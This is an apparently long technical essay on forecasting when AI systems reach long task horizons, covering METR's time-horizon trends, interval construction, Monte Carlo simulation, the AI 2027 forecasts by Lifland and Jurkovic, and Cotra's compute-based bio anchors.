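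The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The paper's discussion section ends the interval in mid-2030, which fits the stated width, but its introduction ends it in mid-2031. When Kwa and colleagues used only systems from 2024 and 2025, the estimate moved to around 2027, but they had little confidence in a trend based on seven systems.

This is a *sampling interval*, which covers noise in the data but assumes that the fitted trend continues. Most of the altered data sets gave a date within those two years because the trend was nearly the same in all of them. A *forecast interval* is meant to contain the actual date with the stated probability, so it also has to allow for the trend changing and for the test tasks being unlike real work, which Kwa and colleagues' calculation does not do.

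Their judgment that most of the uncertainty comes from the omitted errors implies a minimum width for the forecast interval. Suppose "most" means more than half of the variance, and the omitted errors are independent of the sampling noise. The total variance is then at least twice the sampling variance, so the interval must be at least √2 times as wide, or 2.8 years instead of two. If sampling noise is a fifth of the variance, the width is 4.5 years. Quoting mid-2028 to mid-2030 as an 80% forecast therefore claims more precision than they did.

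### Choosing the data window

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. It gave a doubling time of 196 days for all systems since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The table applies each figure to a starting horizon of 16 hours.

| Data used | Doubling time | Wait for 167 hours | Wait for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
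| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 months | 45 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 15 months | 30 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |

The choice of window changes the doubling time by more than a factor of two, a wider range than the 2025 paper's entire sampling interval. A long window may average over a period that no longer resembles the present, but a short one contains few systems, released close together, so the slope of the fitted line can easily change.

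For N systems spread evenly over L years, the standard error of the slope is about s × √12 / (L × √N), where s is the typical distance of a system from the trend line. If s is half a doubling, 12 systems over six years give a standard error of 0.08 doublings a year, while six systems over 16 months give 0.53. The first hint of a speed-up in 2024 was based on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update.

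The evidence that growth has sped up is stronger than it was in 2025, when Kwa and colleagues found growth only about 20% faster since 2023 than since 2019. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, October 2026), a study of whether companies will build their own software instead of buying it, gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, almost the same as METR's January figure. At that pace, the horizon grows from a working day of 8 hours to a week of 40 hours in 10 months, to a month of 167 hours in 9 more, and to a year of 2,000 hours in a further 15. Malo and colleagues call their projections an extrapolation, not a forecast of what customers will do.

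A forecaster who picks the steepest recent stretch of the chart will tend to overestimate growth, because some of that steepness is luck.

A short window is better justified when a known cause explains the change in growth. *METR Time Horizons* links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, a method that trains systems by rewarding successful attempts, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. If that is right, the 89-day figure is better suited to forecasting the next year than the next five years.

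In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR corrected the January figures, reducing recent systems' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, so it shifts a forecast date by about six weeks if horizons double every four months. The choice of window for fitting the trend has a much larger effect.

### The ceiling on measurement

To estimate the task length at which a system succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. If a system succeeds at most of the longest tasks, there are few failures to fit, and the estimate depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. This already affected Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimate was 2.7 times the lower end of its interval, while the upper end was 4.2 times the estimate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks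 lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR attributed the high upper end to limited test data.

METR can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it reported the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, as "at least 16 hours". Statisticians call such a value *censored*, because only a lower limit is known. A forecaster who enters it as exactly 16 hours will underestimate growth. For example, if one system's true horizon is 16 hours and its successor's is 64, recording both as 16 hides two doublings. The fit should treat the value as a minimum, which makes the error in H0 lopsided. The data don't rule out a true horizon of 64 hours, which would bring every date in the table forward by two doubling times.

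Some forecasters get past the ceiling by extrapolating an index of many benchmarks. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI systems, correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR tested. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the strongest available systems can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, about one doubling above 16 hours. The index can still score systems at that level, but the conversion into hours was calibrated only on systems whose horizons METR could measure.

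### Treating the trend as a random walk

Fitting a straight line implies that a system above the line is a temporary exception, whereas starting the forecast from the latest system's own horizon assumes that its gains are permanent and that later growth builds on them.

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond used that assumption to forecast the costs of technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016). Their model is a *random walk with drift*. Applied to time horizons, with y_t as the base-2 logarithm of the horizon in year t, it is

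y_(t+1) = y_t + μ + ε_t,

where μ is the average number of doublings per year and ε_t is a random shock with standard deviation σ. The best estimate of μ from m years of data is the total change divided by m.

A forecast τ years ahead can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks arrive every year, and because they are permanent they add up to a variance of σ²τ. The estimate of μ is also off, with a variance of σ²/m, and the forecast repeats that error τ times, which contributes σ²τ²/m. The two errors are independent because one comes from the future and the other from the past, so the total is

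error variance = σ² × (τ + τ²/m).

The table gives the resulting standard deviation in units of σ, for six years of data and for two.

| Years ahead (τ) | Six years of data | Two years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

A short data window adds little error to a forecast one year ahead but considerable error to one six years ahead. When the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover, the error in μ is the largest source of forecast error.

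METR had six years of data, and its one-month target was about four years away. With those values, the formula gives a variance of 6.7σ², or a standard deviation of 2.6σ. The January doubling times give a rough estimate of σ. Growth averaged 1.9 doublings a year over the whole series and 4.1 since 2024, so a typical shock of one doubling a year seems reasonable. The 80% interval is then 3.3 doublings either side of the forecast. At 207 days per doubling, that is roughly 1.9 years either side, so the interval is nearly four years wide. METR's two-year interval would require shocks half as large.

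Farmer and Lafond checked their model by *hindcasting*, which means making forecasts from past dates with only the data available at the time. They used cost records for 53 technologies and scaled each technology's forecast errors by how erratic its costs had been. The scaled errors for both short and long forecasts fell close to a single distribution that the model predicted. To get this result, they had to allow for correlation between shocks in neighbouring years, which makes long forecasts less certain than the simple formula implies.

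The hindcasts are good evidence that errors grow in this way for technologies that improve exponentially, but weaker evidence about the size of the errors for AI. The cost of a solar panel can be measured the same way in any decade, whereas METR has had to replace its tasks as systems became too capable for them, and it has only a few years of data for estimating σ.

### Which series to extrapolate

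All these methods assume that the forecaster is extrapolating the right series. Two sets of evidence from inside AI companies, both published in November 2026, support opposite conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main evidence that growth has sped up. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought most of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

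If the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the index, growth 1.9 times as fast divides the doubling time by 1.9. A doubling time of 131 days becomes 69 days, and the time for the horizon to grow from 16 hours to 2,000 hours falls from 30 months to 16 months. But the factor of 1.9 is less certain than its interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. With a factor of 1.4, the horizon takes 21 months to reach 2,000 hours.

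For most forecasts, 1.4 is the more relevant figure. A milestone counts as met when any company's system reaches it, so the forecaster needs the growth rate of the best system at each date. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and a company that starts behind can grow faster than the frontier without moving it. However, the newest models in METR's data are unreleased. The newsletter thezvi points out that the public models alone could still fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, and that the unreleased models rule this out. If other companies also have stronger unreleased models, a comparison based on their public releases understates the frontier's growth.

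METR had doubts about the estimate. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle these questions. A doubling time fitted to systems released since October 2025 already includes some of the acceleration, which creates a risk of double counting.

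Naam uses evidence from work that researchers actually gave to AI systems. He calculates that the systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons predicted from the capabilities index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. METR's use of newcomers' times could explain up to a tenfold gap, which leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

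A constant gap would change H0 but not D. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, as the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* allows a rough check. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. For each month, a logistic curve through the two success rates, placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a horizon.

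| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work doubled almost as fast as on METR's tasks, but the 80% horizon barely changed. The curve of success rate against task length became flatter because agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. The 80% figures are much less reliable than the 50% ones, because they come from extending a curve drawn through two points to tasks far shorter than those in either group. But Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar pattern on METR's tests. The Decoder reported that the model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. Its 50% horizon was nearly 11 times as long, roughly twice the usual ratio.

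OpenAI's figures may also understate progress. As agents improve, researchers probably give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hold down the success rate. A shift in the mix of work could also move the average without any change in the agents, because the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. METR's tests avoid this problem because every system attempts the same tasks. But they favour work that can be checked automatically, and Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in just this kind of work.

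R has to describe the same kind of work as the series the forecaster picks. A forecast based on OpenAI's internal work can use Lifland's figure of 6 months of real coding (about 1,000 hours) without his conversion to METR's tasks.

| | METR's tasks | OpenAI's internal work |
|---|---|---|
| Required horizon | 20,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Wait, using 50% horizons | 44 months | 44 months |
| Wait, using 80% horizons | 53 months | 18 years |

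The METR column starts from 16 hours at 50% success and from Claude Mythos Preview's 4 hours at 80%, and both horizons double every 131 days. The exact match in the middle row is luck, but it shows that the lower horizons on real work need not delay the date once R is in the same units. The disagreement is almost entirely about reliability. Lifland and Jurkovic set their milestone at 80% success, so their forecast depends on whether the 80% horizon on real work is growing as slowly as seven months of one company's data suggest.

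## Combining the two uncertainties into a distribution of dates

After choosing a series to extrapolate, a forecaster has one distribution for the required horizon and another for the doubling time, D. The wait is D multiplied by n, the number of doublings still needed to reach the required horizon, so the distribution of dates follows from the distribution of this product. A short formula gives each input's share of the spread, and a simulation gives the dates.

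### How much each input contributes

Write the doubling time as a central value D plus an error d, and the number of doublings as a central value n plus an error e. Then

T = (D + d)(n + e) = Dn + De + nd + de.

The last term is the product of two errors, and it is small when both errors are small. Without it, T is a constant plus De plus nd. If the two errors are independent, their variances add:

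Var(T) ≈ D² × Var(n) + n² × Var(D).

Being off by one in the number of doublings, n, shifts the forecast date by one doubling time, D. If D itself is off by one month, the date shifts by n months, because the error repeats with every doubling.

The calculation below uses inputs from Lifland and Jurkovic's April 2025 forecast. They set H0 at 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and D at 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland set R at 10 working years, with an interval from 1 month to 1,200 years. The calculation assumes a constant doubling time, and neither Lifland nor Jurkovic published its results.

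Ten working years is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times 15 minutes, so n is 16.3 doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, T is about 73 months. Counting from March 2025, that gives spring 2031.

The interval for R spans 13.8 doublings. The 10th and 90th percentiles of a normal distribution are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation of n is 5.4 doublings, or 24 months at 4.5 months per doubling. The same calculation for the logarithm of D gives a standard deviation of ln(9/2.5)/2.56 = 0.5. The standard deviation of D is therefore about half its central value, or 2.25 months, which adds up to 37 months over 16.3 doublings. The combined standard deviation is √(24² + 37²), or 44 months.

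The doubling time, D, accounts for roughly 70% of the variance in the date, even though it ranges only from 2.5 to 9 months while the required task length, R, ranges from a month to over a millennium. R matters less because it affects the date only through its logarithm, whereas any change in D is multiplied by the 16 doublings.

D's share of the variance falls as systems improve and n shrinks. With Lifland's spreads, D and R contribute equally when 10.8 doublings remain. Starting from the 4-hour 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, 12.3 doublings remain and D accounts for 56% of the variance. With five doublings left, it would account for 18%. A forecaster should therefore work on the growth rate first to narrow a long-range forecast, and on R first for a milestone a few doublings away.

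The variance formula is less useful for the interval, because D and n multiply and so do their errors. Going 1.28 standard deviations either side of 73 months gives August 2026 to the start of 2036, which treats early and late errors as equally large. Relative to their central values, n has a standard deviation of 0.33 and D has one of 0.5, which combine to √(0.33² + 0.5²) = 0.6. The 80% interval therefore extends a factor of e^(1.28 × 0.6), or 2.16, either side of the median, from 34 to 158 months, or early 2028 to mid-2038. The late end is seven years after the median, and the early end is just over three years before it. The distribution peaks in mid-2029, before the median.

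### Simulating the date

A *Monte Carlo simulation* draws random values for the inputs, calculates the date they imply, and repeats this thousands of times. It needs no approximation, and it can handle extra terms that the formula cannot.

1. Describe each uncertain input with a distribution. If the input is lognormal with an 80% interval from a to b, its median is √(ab) and the standard deviation of its natural logarithm is ln(b/a)/2.56.
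2. Draw one value of R and one value of D.
3. Calculate n = log2(R/H0). If the result is negative, the horizon is already long enough, so set n to zero.
4. Multiply n by D to get the wait.
5. Draw a value for each separate delay and add it to the wait.
6. Add the wait to the date on which H0 was measured, and record the result.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 at least several thousand times, sort the recorded dates and read off the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.
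8. Run the simulation again with one input fixed at its median. The amount by which the interval narrows shows how much that input matters.

Step 1 can reveal inconsistent inputs. A lognormal with Lifland and Jurkovic's interval for D, 2.5 to 9 months, has a median of 4.74 months (the square root of 2.5 × 9), not the 4.5 months they state. Using 4.74 moves the median date from spring to August 2031. The stated figures for R are consistent, since the square root of 1/12 × 1,200 is 10 years.

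For the worked example, the numerical product has a median in early 2031 and an interval from about autumn 2027 to autumn 2037. Both ends are some months earlier than in the hand calculation, which treated n as lognormal when it is normal. The numerical standard deviation is larger, about 54 months instead of 44, partly because the formula leaves out the product of the two errors. The formula is accurate enough to show which input matters most, but the simulation is a better source for percentiles that will be published.

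The random draws also add a little noise. With 5,000 runs, the standard error in this example is a little under a month for the median and about two months for the 90th percentile. A forecaster therefore can't tell a difference of a month or two between versions of a model from this noise without using many more runs.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave H0 no uncertainty, which makes little difference here. If METR's horizons are accurate to within a factor of two, their error has a standard deviation of about half a doubling, or two months, compared with 24 months from R.

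### The published AI 2027 forecasts

The table compares the hand calculation with the forecasts Lifland and Jurkovic published. For Jurkovic, the calculation uses his median R of 253 hours, which is 10 doublings from 15 minutes. Their *time-horizon-extension* method makes some additions to the method in the worked example, and their *benchmarks-and-gaps* method adds up separate delays.

| Forecast for a superhuman coder | Median | 80% interval |
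|---|---|---|
| Lifland's inputs, hand calculation | Spring 2031 | Early 2028 to mid-2038 |
| Lifland, time-horizon extension, April 2025 | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 |
| Lifland, time-horizon extension, May 2025 | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 |
| Lifland, benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 |
| Lifland, benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 |
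| Jurkovic's inputs, hand calculation | Late 2028 | Late 2026 to early 2033 |
| Jurkovic, time-horizon extension, April 2025 | 2027 | 2025 to 2033 |
| Jurkovic, benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2027 | 2025 to 2044 |

Lifland made the May revision alone, so Jurkovic has no figures for it.

Lifland's published April median is more than three and a half years earlier than the hand calculation, although both use the same R, D and H0. Most of the difference comes from two assumptions that the hand calculation leaves out. The first concerns the shape of the curve. In AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said he gave a 45% probability to a constant doubling time, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down. The second is that AI systems speed up AI research before they can automate it.

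The AI Futures Project's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes with a comparison that separates the effect of research speed-ups from that of superexponential growth. With every input at its median and the speed-ups included, the AI 2027 time-horizon method gives September 2028 if growth is exponential and January 2027 if it is superexponential. The hand calculation, which omits the speed-ups, gives mid-2031 after adding the method's short delays. The speed-ups therefore bring the date forward by nearly three years, and superexponential growth by another 20 months.

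These assumptions also make the disagreement about R less visible in the forecast dates. Lifland's median for R is 79 times Jurkovic's, which puts their hand-calculated dates 28 months apart, yet both published time-horizon forecasts have a median in 2027. If progress accelerates on the way to the milestone, the last doublings take little time, so their number matters less.

The May revision supports this explanation of the difference. Lifland reported that allowing for diminishing returns to research added 13 months to the median of the time-horizon method, and that making superexponential growth less likely at short horizons added 5. No other change moved the median by more than 3 months. In December 2025, he and Jurkovic disclosed a coding error that had exaggerated the research speed-ups in the original forecast and made its median about nine months too early.

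Both forecasters adjusted the output of these models to allow for geopolitics, the economy and other factors the models left out. Lifland's median was then 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Lifland had moved his date later because he expected the model to contain mistakes he did not know about, and by December 2025 he thought the later date looked more accurate.

Lifland told AXRP that the *AI 2027* team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the single most likely one. In his May time-horizon forecast, the most likely year is 2027, while the median is February 2029. A distribution with a long right tail peaks before its median, so a scenario set in the most likely year is faster than the forecaster's median.

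### Delays for cost, speed and unreleased models

Lifland and Jurkovic's definition of a superhuman coder requires two things besides a long enough horizon. The company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent must complete tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The time-horizon method adds 4 months for these two requirements, with an 80% interval from half a month to 30 months.

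Lifland based the figure on how fast AI gets cheaper. In data from the research group Epoch AI, the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. He estimated that a system starting at human cost and speed would need 6.9 months, then roughly halved this because the systems METR tested were already cheaper and faster than people. He later found a mistake in the reasoning. If doubling workers' speed is equivalent to quadrupling their number, then 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast, provide about 27,000 times as much parallel labour. On that basis, his two data sources would have given 0.7 and 1.9 years instead of 6.9 months.

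The second adjustment is 1.2 months, with an interval from a quarter of a month to 6 months, for how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. Lifland and Jurkovic subtracted this gap because METR's trend came from released models and they were forecasting when a company would have a superhuman coder internally. Someone who starts from the internal date and wants to know when outsiders will get the system has to add the gap.

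At their medians, the two adjustments together add 2.8 months, but the cost-and-speed delay has a larger effect than its median suggests. A lognormal with an interval from 0.5 to 30 months has a mean of about 14 months, because a few draws are very long. Adding this delay to the 73-month wait moves the median to about 84 months, rather than the 77 months given by summing the two medians.

### Adding up delays in benchmarks and gaps

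The median of a sum usually exceeds the sum of the medians when the parts have long right tails. A delay with a median of 6.9 months can be at most 6.9 months shorter than its median, but it can easily be 40 months longer. With several delays, at least one is likely to be long enough to outweigh the short ones. The mean of the total always equals the sum of the means, so the median of the total tends to lie between the sum of the medians and the sum of the means.

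This affects the whole benchmarks-and-gaps forecast, which has three stages. It starts with the date when AI systems saturate RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks with numerical scores. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks and defined saturation as a score of 1.5, which beats about 95% of human attempts. A logistic curve fitted to past scores reached that level in 2026. They assumed the curve would level off at about 2, so it was almost certain to reach 1.5 eventually. For the simulation, they each set their own interval for the saturation date. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

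In the second stage, the horizon grows from its level at saturation to the level required for well-specified coding projects. Lifland's median for this stage was 18 months, with an interval from 2 to 144 months. The third stage consists of the six further gaps that Lifland used to avoid a 10-year R.

| Gap | Lifland's median and 80% interval, in months | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Large codebases | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 8 |
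| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 21 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 2 |
| Specialised company work | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 3 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 22 |
| Unforeseen difficulties | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 13 |

The six medians add up to 25 months, while the six means, calculated from the intervals, add up to 68 months. Adding the medians therefore gives a misleadingly early date.

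All these gaps are in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The simulation converts them into calendar time, which is shorter when AI speeds up research. It also halves the growth of computing power from 2029, on the assumption that investment cannot keep rising so fast.

Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated the same gaps and gave longer medians for most of them, including 18 months for feedback and 15 for unforeseen difficulties. With the horizon stage included, the medians total 33 months for Jurkovic, 42 for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch. The resulting forecasts have medians of 2027, 2028 and 2032, respectively.

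### What correlation does to the width

The total also depends on whether the gaps tend to be long together. Lifland and Jurkovic expected this because the difficulties are probably related, so they gave the gaps a correlation of 0.7. In each run, the simulation draws correlated normal values, one for each gap, converts each value into a percentile, and uses the length at that percentile of that gap's distribution.

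The next table shows approximate totals for Lifland's six gaps at three levels of correlation, before any research speed-ups.

| Correlation | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 months | 45 months | 130 months |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 30 months | 150 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 25 months | 150 months |

If the gaps are independent, long and short ones partly offset each other, so a total under 18 months is unlikely. If their correlation is 1, all the gaps in a run fall at the same percentile, so each percentile of the total is the sum of the gaps' values at that percentile. The median of the sum equals the sum of the medians only in that case.

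Correlation between the gaps widens the interval and lowers the median. The choice of 0.7 mainly affects the early dates. It leaves a 10% chance that all six gaps together take about six months of progress, which would be almost impossible if the gaps were independent. A forecast that gives a significant probability to a very early date therefore depends on the view that the remaining difficulties are largely the same difficulty. Lifland and Jurkovic argued for this only briefly.

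The published intervals are close to what perfect correlation between the stages would give. If every stage matched Lifland's 10th-percentile estimate, a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2026, and if every stage matched his 90th, it would arrive in 2055. His April interval ran from December 2025 to after 2050.

R and D can also be correlated, although the variance formula assumes that they are not. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithm of D and n, the interval in the worked example widens and runs from August 2027 to 2040. With a correlation of −0.5, it narrows and runs from late 2028 to late 2035. The median barely changes either way.

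The correlation between R and D could plausibly have either sign. If long tasks require skills that current training does not teach, R and D may both be long, which makes the correlation positive. The correlation is negative if training on easily checked work drives METR's trend, because D is then short on METR's tasks, but those tasks are a poor guide to real jobs, so R has to be long. Similarly, in the AI Futures Project post, Kokotajlo was unsure whether he could switch from superexponential to exponential growth without changing R, because the switch changed how he interpreted horizon lengths in general. A forecaster who asks separate experts for R and D will miss any such connection.

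### Noise along the path

Even if R and D were known exactly, the date would still be uncertain, because progress is uneven and a run of good or bad years would move it. The random walk with drift that Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs can model this unevenness. If the logarithm of the horizon drifts upwards by 1/D doublings per month and random shocks add a variance of σ² per month, then T is the *first-passage time*, the first time the walk has risen by n doublings.

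In continuous time, the first-passage time follows an *inverse Gaussian distribution*, whose density is

f(t) = n / (σ√(2πt³)) × exp(−(n − t/D)² / (2σ²t)).

Its mean and variance are

mean = nD, variance = nσ²D³.

Noise leaves the mean date the same as in the simple formula, but it skews the distribution to the right because a walk that has fallen behind still has to cover the remaining distance.

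A shock of one doubling a year, the rough figure from METR's doubling times, corresponds to a σ² of 1/12 per month. In Lifland's case, with 16.3 doublings at 4.5 months each, this noise gives the date a standard deviation of 11 months. Combining that in quadrature with the 24 months from R and the 37 from D raises the total standard deviation only from 44 months to 45, so leaving out the noise makes little difference.

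Noise matters much more for near milestones. The standard deviation divided by the mean is σ√(D/n), which shrinks as the number of doublings, n, grows because fast and slow stretches average out. Growing from 16 hours to 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, or 13.5 months at four months per doubling, with a standard deviation of about 4 months. Even a forecaster who knew both R and D would need an 80% interval from roughly 9 to 19 months.

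A simulation can include the noise by drawing the wait in step 4 from an inverse Gaussian with mean nD and the variance above, instead of multiplying n by D. The earlier formula for random-walk forecast error had a second term for uncertainty in the average growth rate. The simulation doesn't need that term because the distribution of D already includes that uncertainty. The continuous walk leaves out the timing of releases. Horizons rise in steps when new models appear, so a system that crosses R may arrive some months after the walk crosses it.

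### The same construction in units of computing power

Cotra's 2020 report combined an uncertain requirement with a growth trend in the same way, five years before METR's time horizons. She measured both in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. R was the compute needed, with 2020 algorithms, to train a model whose effect on the world would match that of the Industrial Revolution. H0 was the compute a developer could afford.

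Nobody knew R, so Cotra took several guesses from biology and gave each a weight. Epoch AI summarised them in 2022.

| Basis for the compute requirement | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime of brain activity | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short training horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium training horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
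| Brain-sized network, long training horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| All neural activity over evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

The training horizons here are Cotra's "effective horizon lengths", which run from one second to a billion seconds of data per useful learning signal.

Cotra replaced D with three trends. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025. She capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest country and expected prices to level off. The result was an 8% chance of such a model before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The 10th percentile was 2031, the median was 2052 and the 90th percentile was after 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid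 suggesting too much precision, and in *Draft report on AI timelines* she called her quantitative estimates "very much in flux".

The growth rates were the weak point. Cotra expected effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post that uses a comparison by John Crox. Her estimates for spending and the price of compute were close, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%.

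Her main source was a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months. She lengthened that to two to three years because she expected slower progress on a less well-defined goal. She also said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects more recent estimates, in which the halving time for language models is six to eight months.

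In the simple formula, changing the growth rate can move the date by a decade. The largest model of 2020, GPT-3, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so the medium-horizon estimate of 3 × 10^34 was 38 doublings away. At 3.6-fold growth a year, each doubling takes 6.5 months and the model arrives in 2041. At 10.7-fold growth, each takes 3.5 months and it arrives in 2031. Cotra's median was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow. When Crox put the newer growth figures into a successor model by Tom Davidson, which added AI's contribution to AI research, he got 2030. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median earlier, to 2040.

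Cotra considered the training horizon, which is part of R, her largest source of uncertainty. The short and long versions differ by a factor of 100,000, or nine years of growth at the pace she assumed, so the choice of horizon matters more than Astral Codex Ten suggests in arguing that it makes little difference over so many orders of magnitude. But the error that made the forecast obsolete was in D, for which her model had no uncertainty. About two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, noted that the model was probably overconfident because it used single values for the price of compute and the efficiency of algorithms. This sets Var(D) to zero in the variance formula, which removes a term that would have been multiplied by n², with n about 38. An interval for D proportionally as wide as Lifland and Jurkovic's would have run from 3.4 to 12.3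 months around her 6.5, just including the 3.5 months that occurred.

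## What changes if growth speeds up or slows down

In the hand calculations so far, every doubling took the same amount of time. If doublings get faster or slower on the way to the required horizon, the median date can move by years, and the width of the interval can change even more.

### Three kinds of growth

Growth is *exponential* if every doubling takes the same time, *superexponential* if each doubling takes less time than the last, and *subexponential* if each takes more. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line, superexponential growth bends upwards, and subexponential growth bends downwards. Infinitely many curves bend upwards, so a forecaster who expects growth to speed up also has to choose a specific curve.

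Lifland and Jurkovic chose a fixed percentage. In their superexponential runs, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes D months, the second takes 0.9D and the third 0.81D, so n doublings take

T = D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)).

Multiplying both sides by 0.9 and subtracting the result from the original cancels everything except the first term and one new last term, which leaves 0.1 × T = D × (1 − 0.9^n). So

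T = D × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1.

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and T approaches 10D without ever passing it. With D at 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Counting from March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever R is. Solving for the horizon gives

H(t) = H0 × (1 − t/(10D))^(−6.6).

This curve starts at 15 minutes and reaches 24 hours at 22.5 months, five working years at 36 months, and about 470 working years at 40.5 months.

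The table shows the wait in months for the 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile of Lifland's distribution for R, with H0 set to 15 minutes and the first doubling taking 4.5 months.

| Each doubling takes | R = 1 month | R = 10 years | R = 1,200 years | Infinite horizon after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% less time | 23 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| 10% less time | 28 | 37 | 41 | 45 |
| 5% less time | 34 | 51 | 63 | 90 |
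| the same time | 42 | 73 | 104 | never |
| 10% more time | 65 | 168 | 365 | never |

Lifland's range for R spans 62 months under exponential growth, but only 13 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In that faster case, an extra doubling near his median adds less than a month to the wait, instead of 4.5 months. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the range spans 25 years.

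The superexponential curve does much less to reduce the effect of uncertainty about D, because T is still proportional to D. With Lifland and Jurkovic's interval for D of 2.5 to 9 months, the horizon becomes infinite 25 to 90 months from now. By the variance formula from the previous section, D accounts for about 94% of the variance under this curve, up from 70% under exponential growth. A forecaster who adopts the curve should therefore spend almost no effort on estimating R and a great deal on estimating the current doubling time and the percentage.

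### The case for superexponential growth

Lifland and Jurkovic gave several reasons for expecting growth to speed up even without AI helping with research. A computational physicist who writes as titotal went through these reasons in a long critique in June 2025. They replied briefly at first, then at length in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

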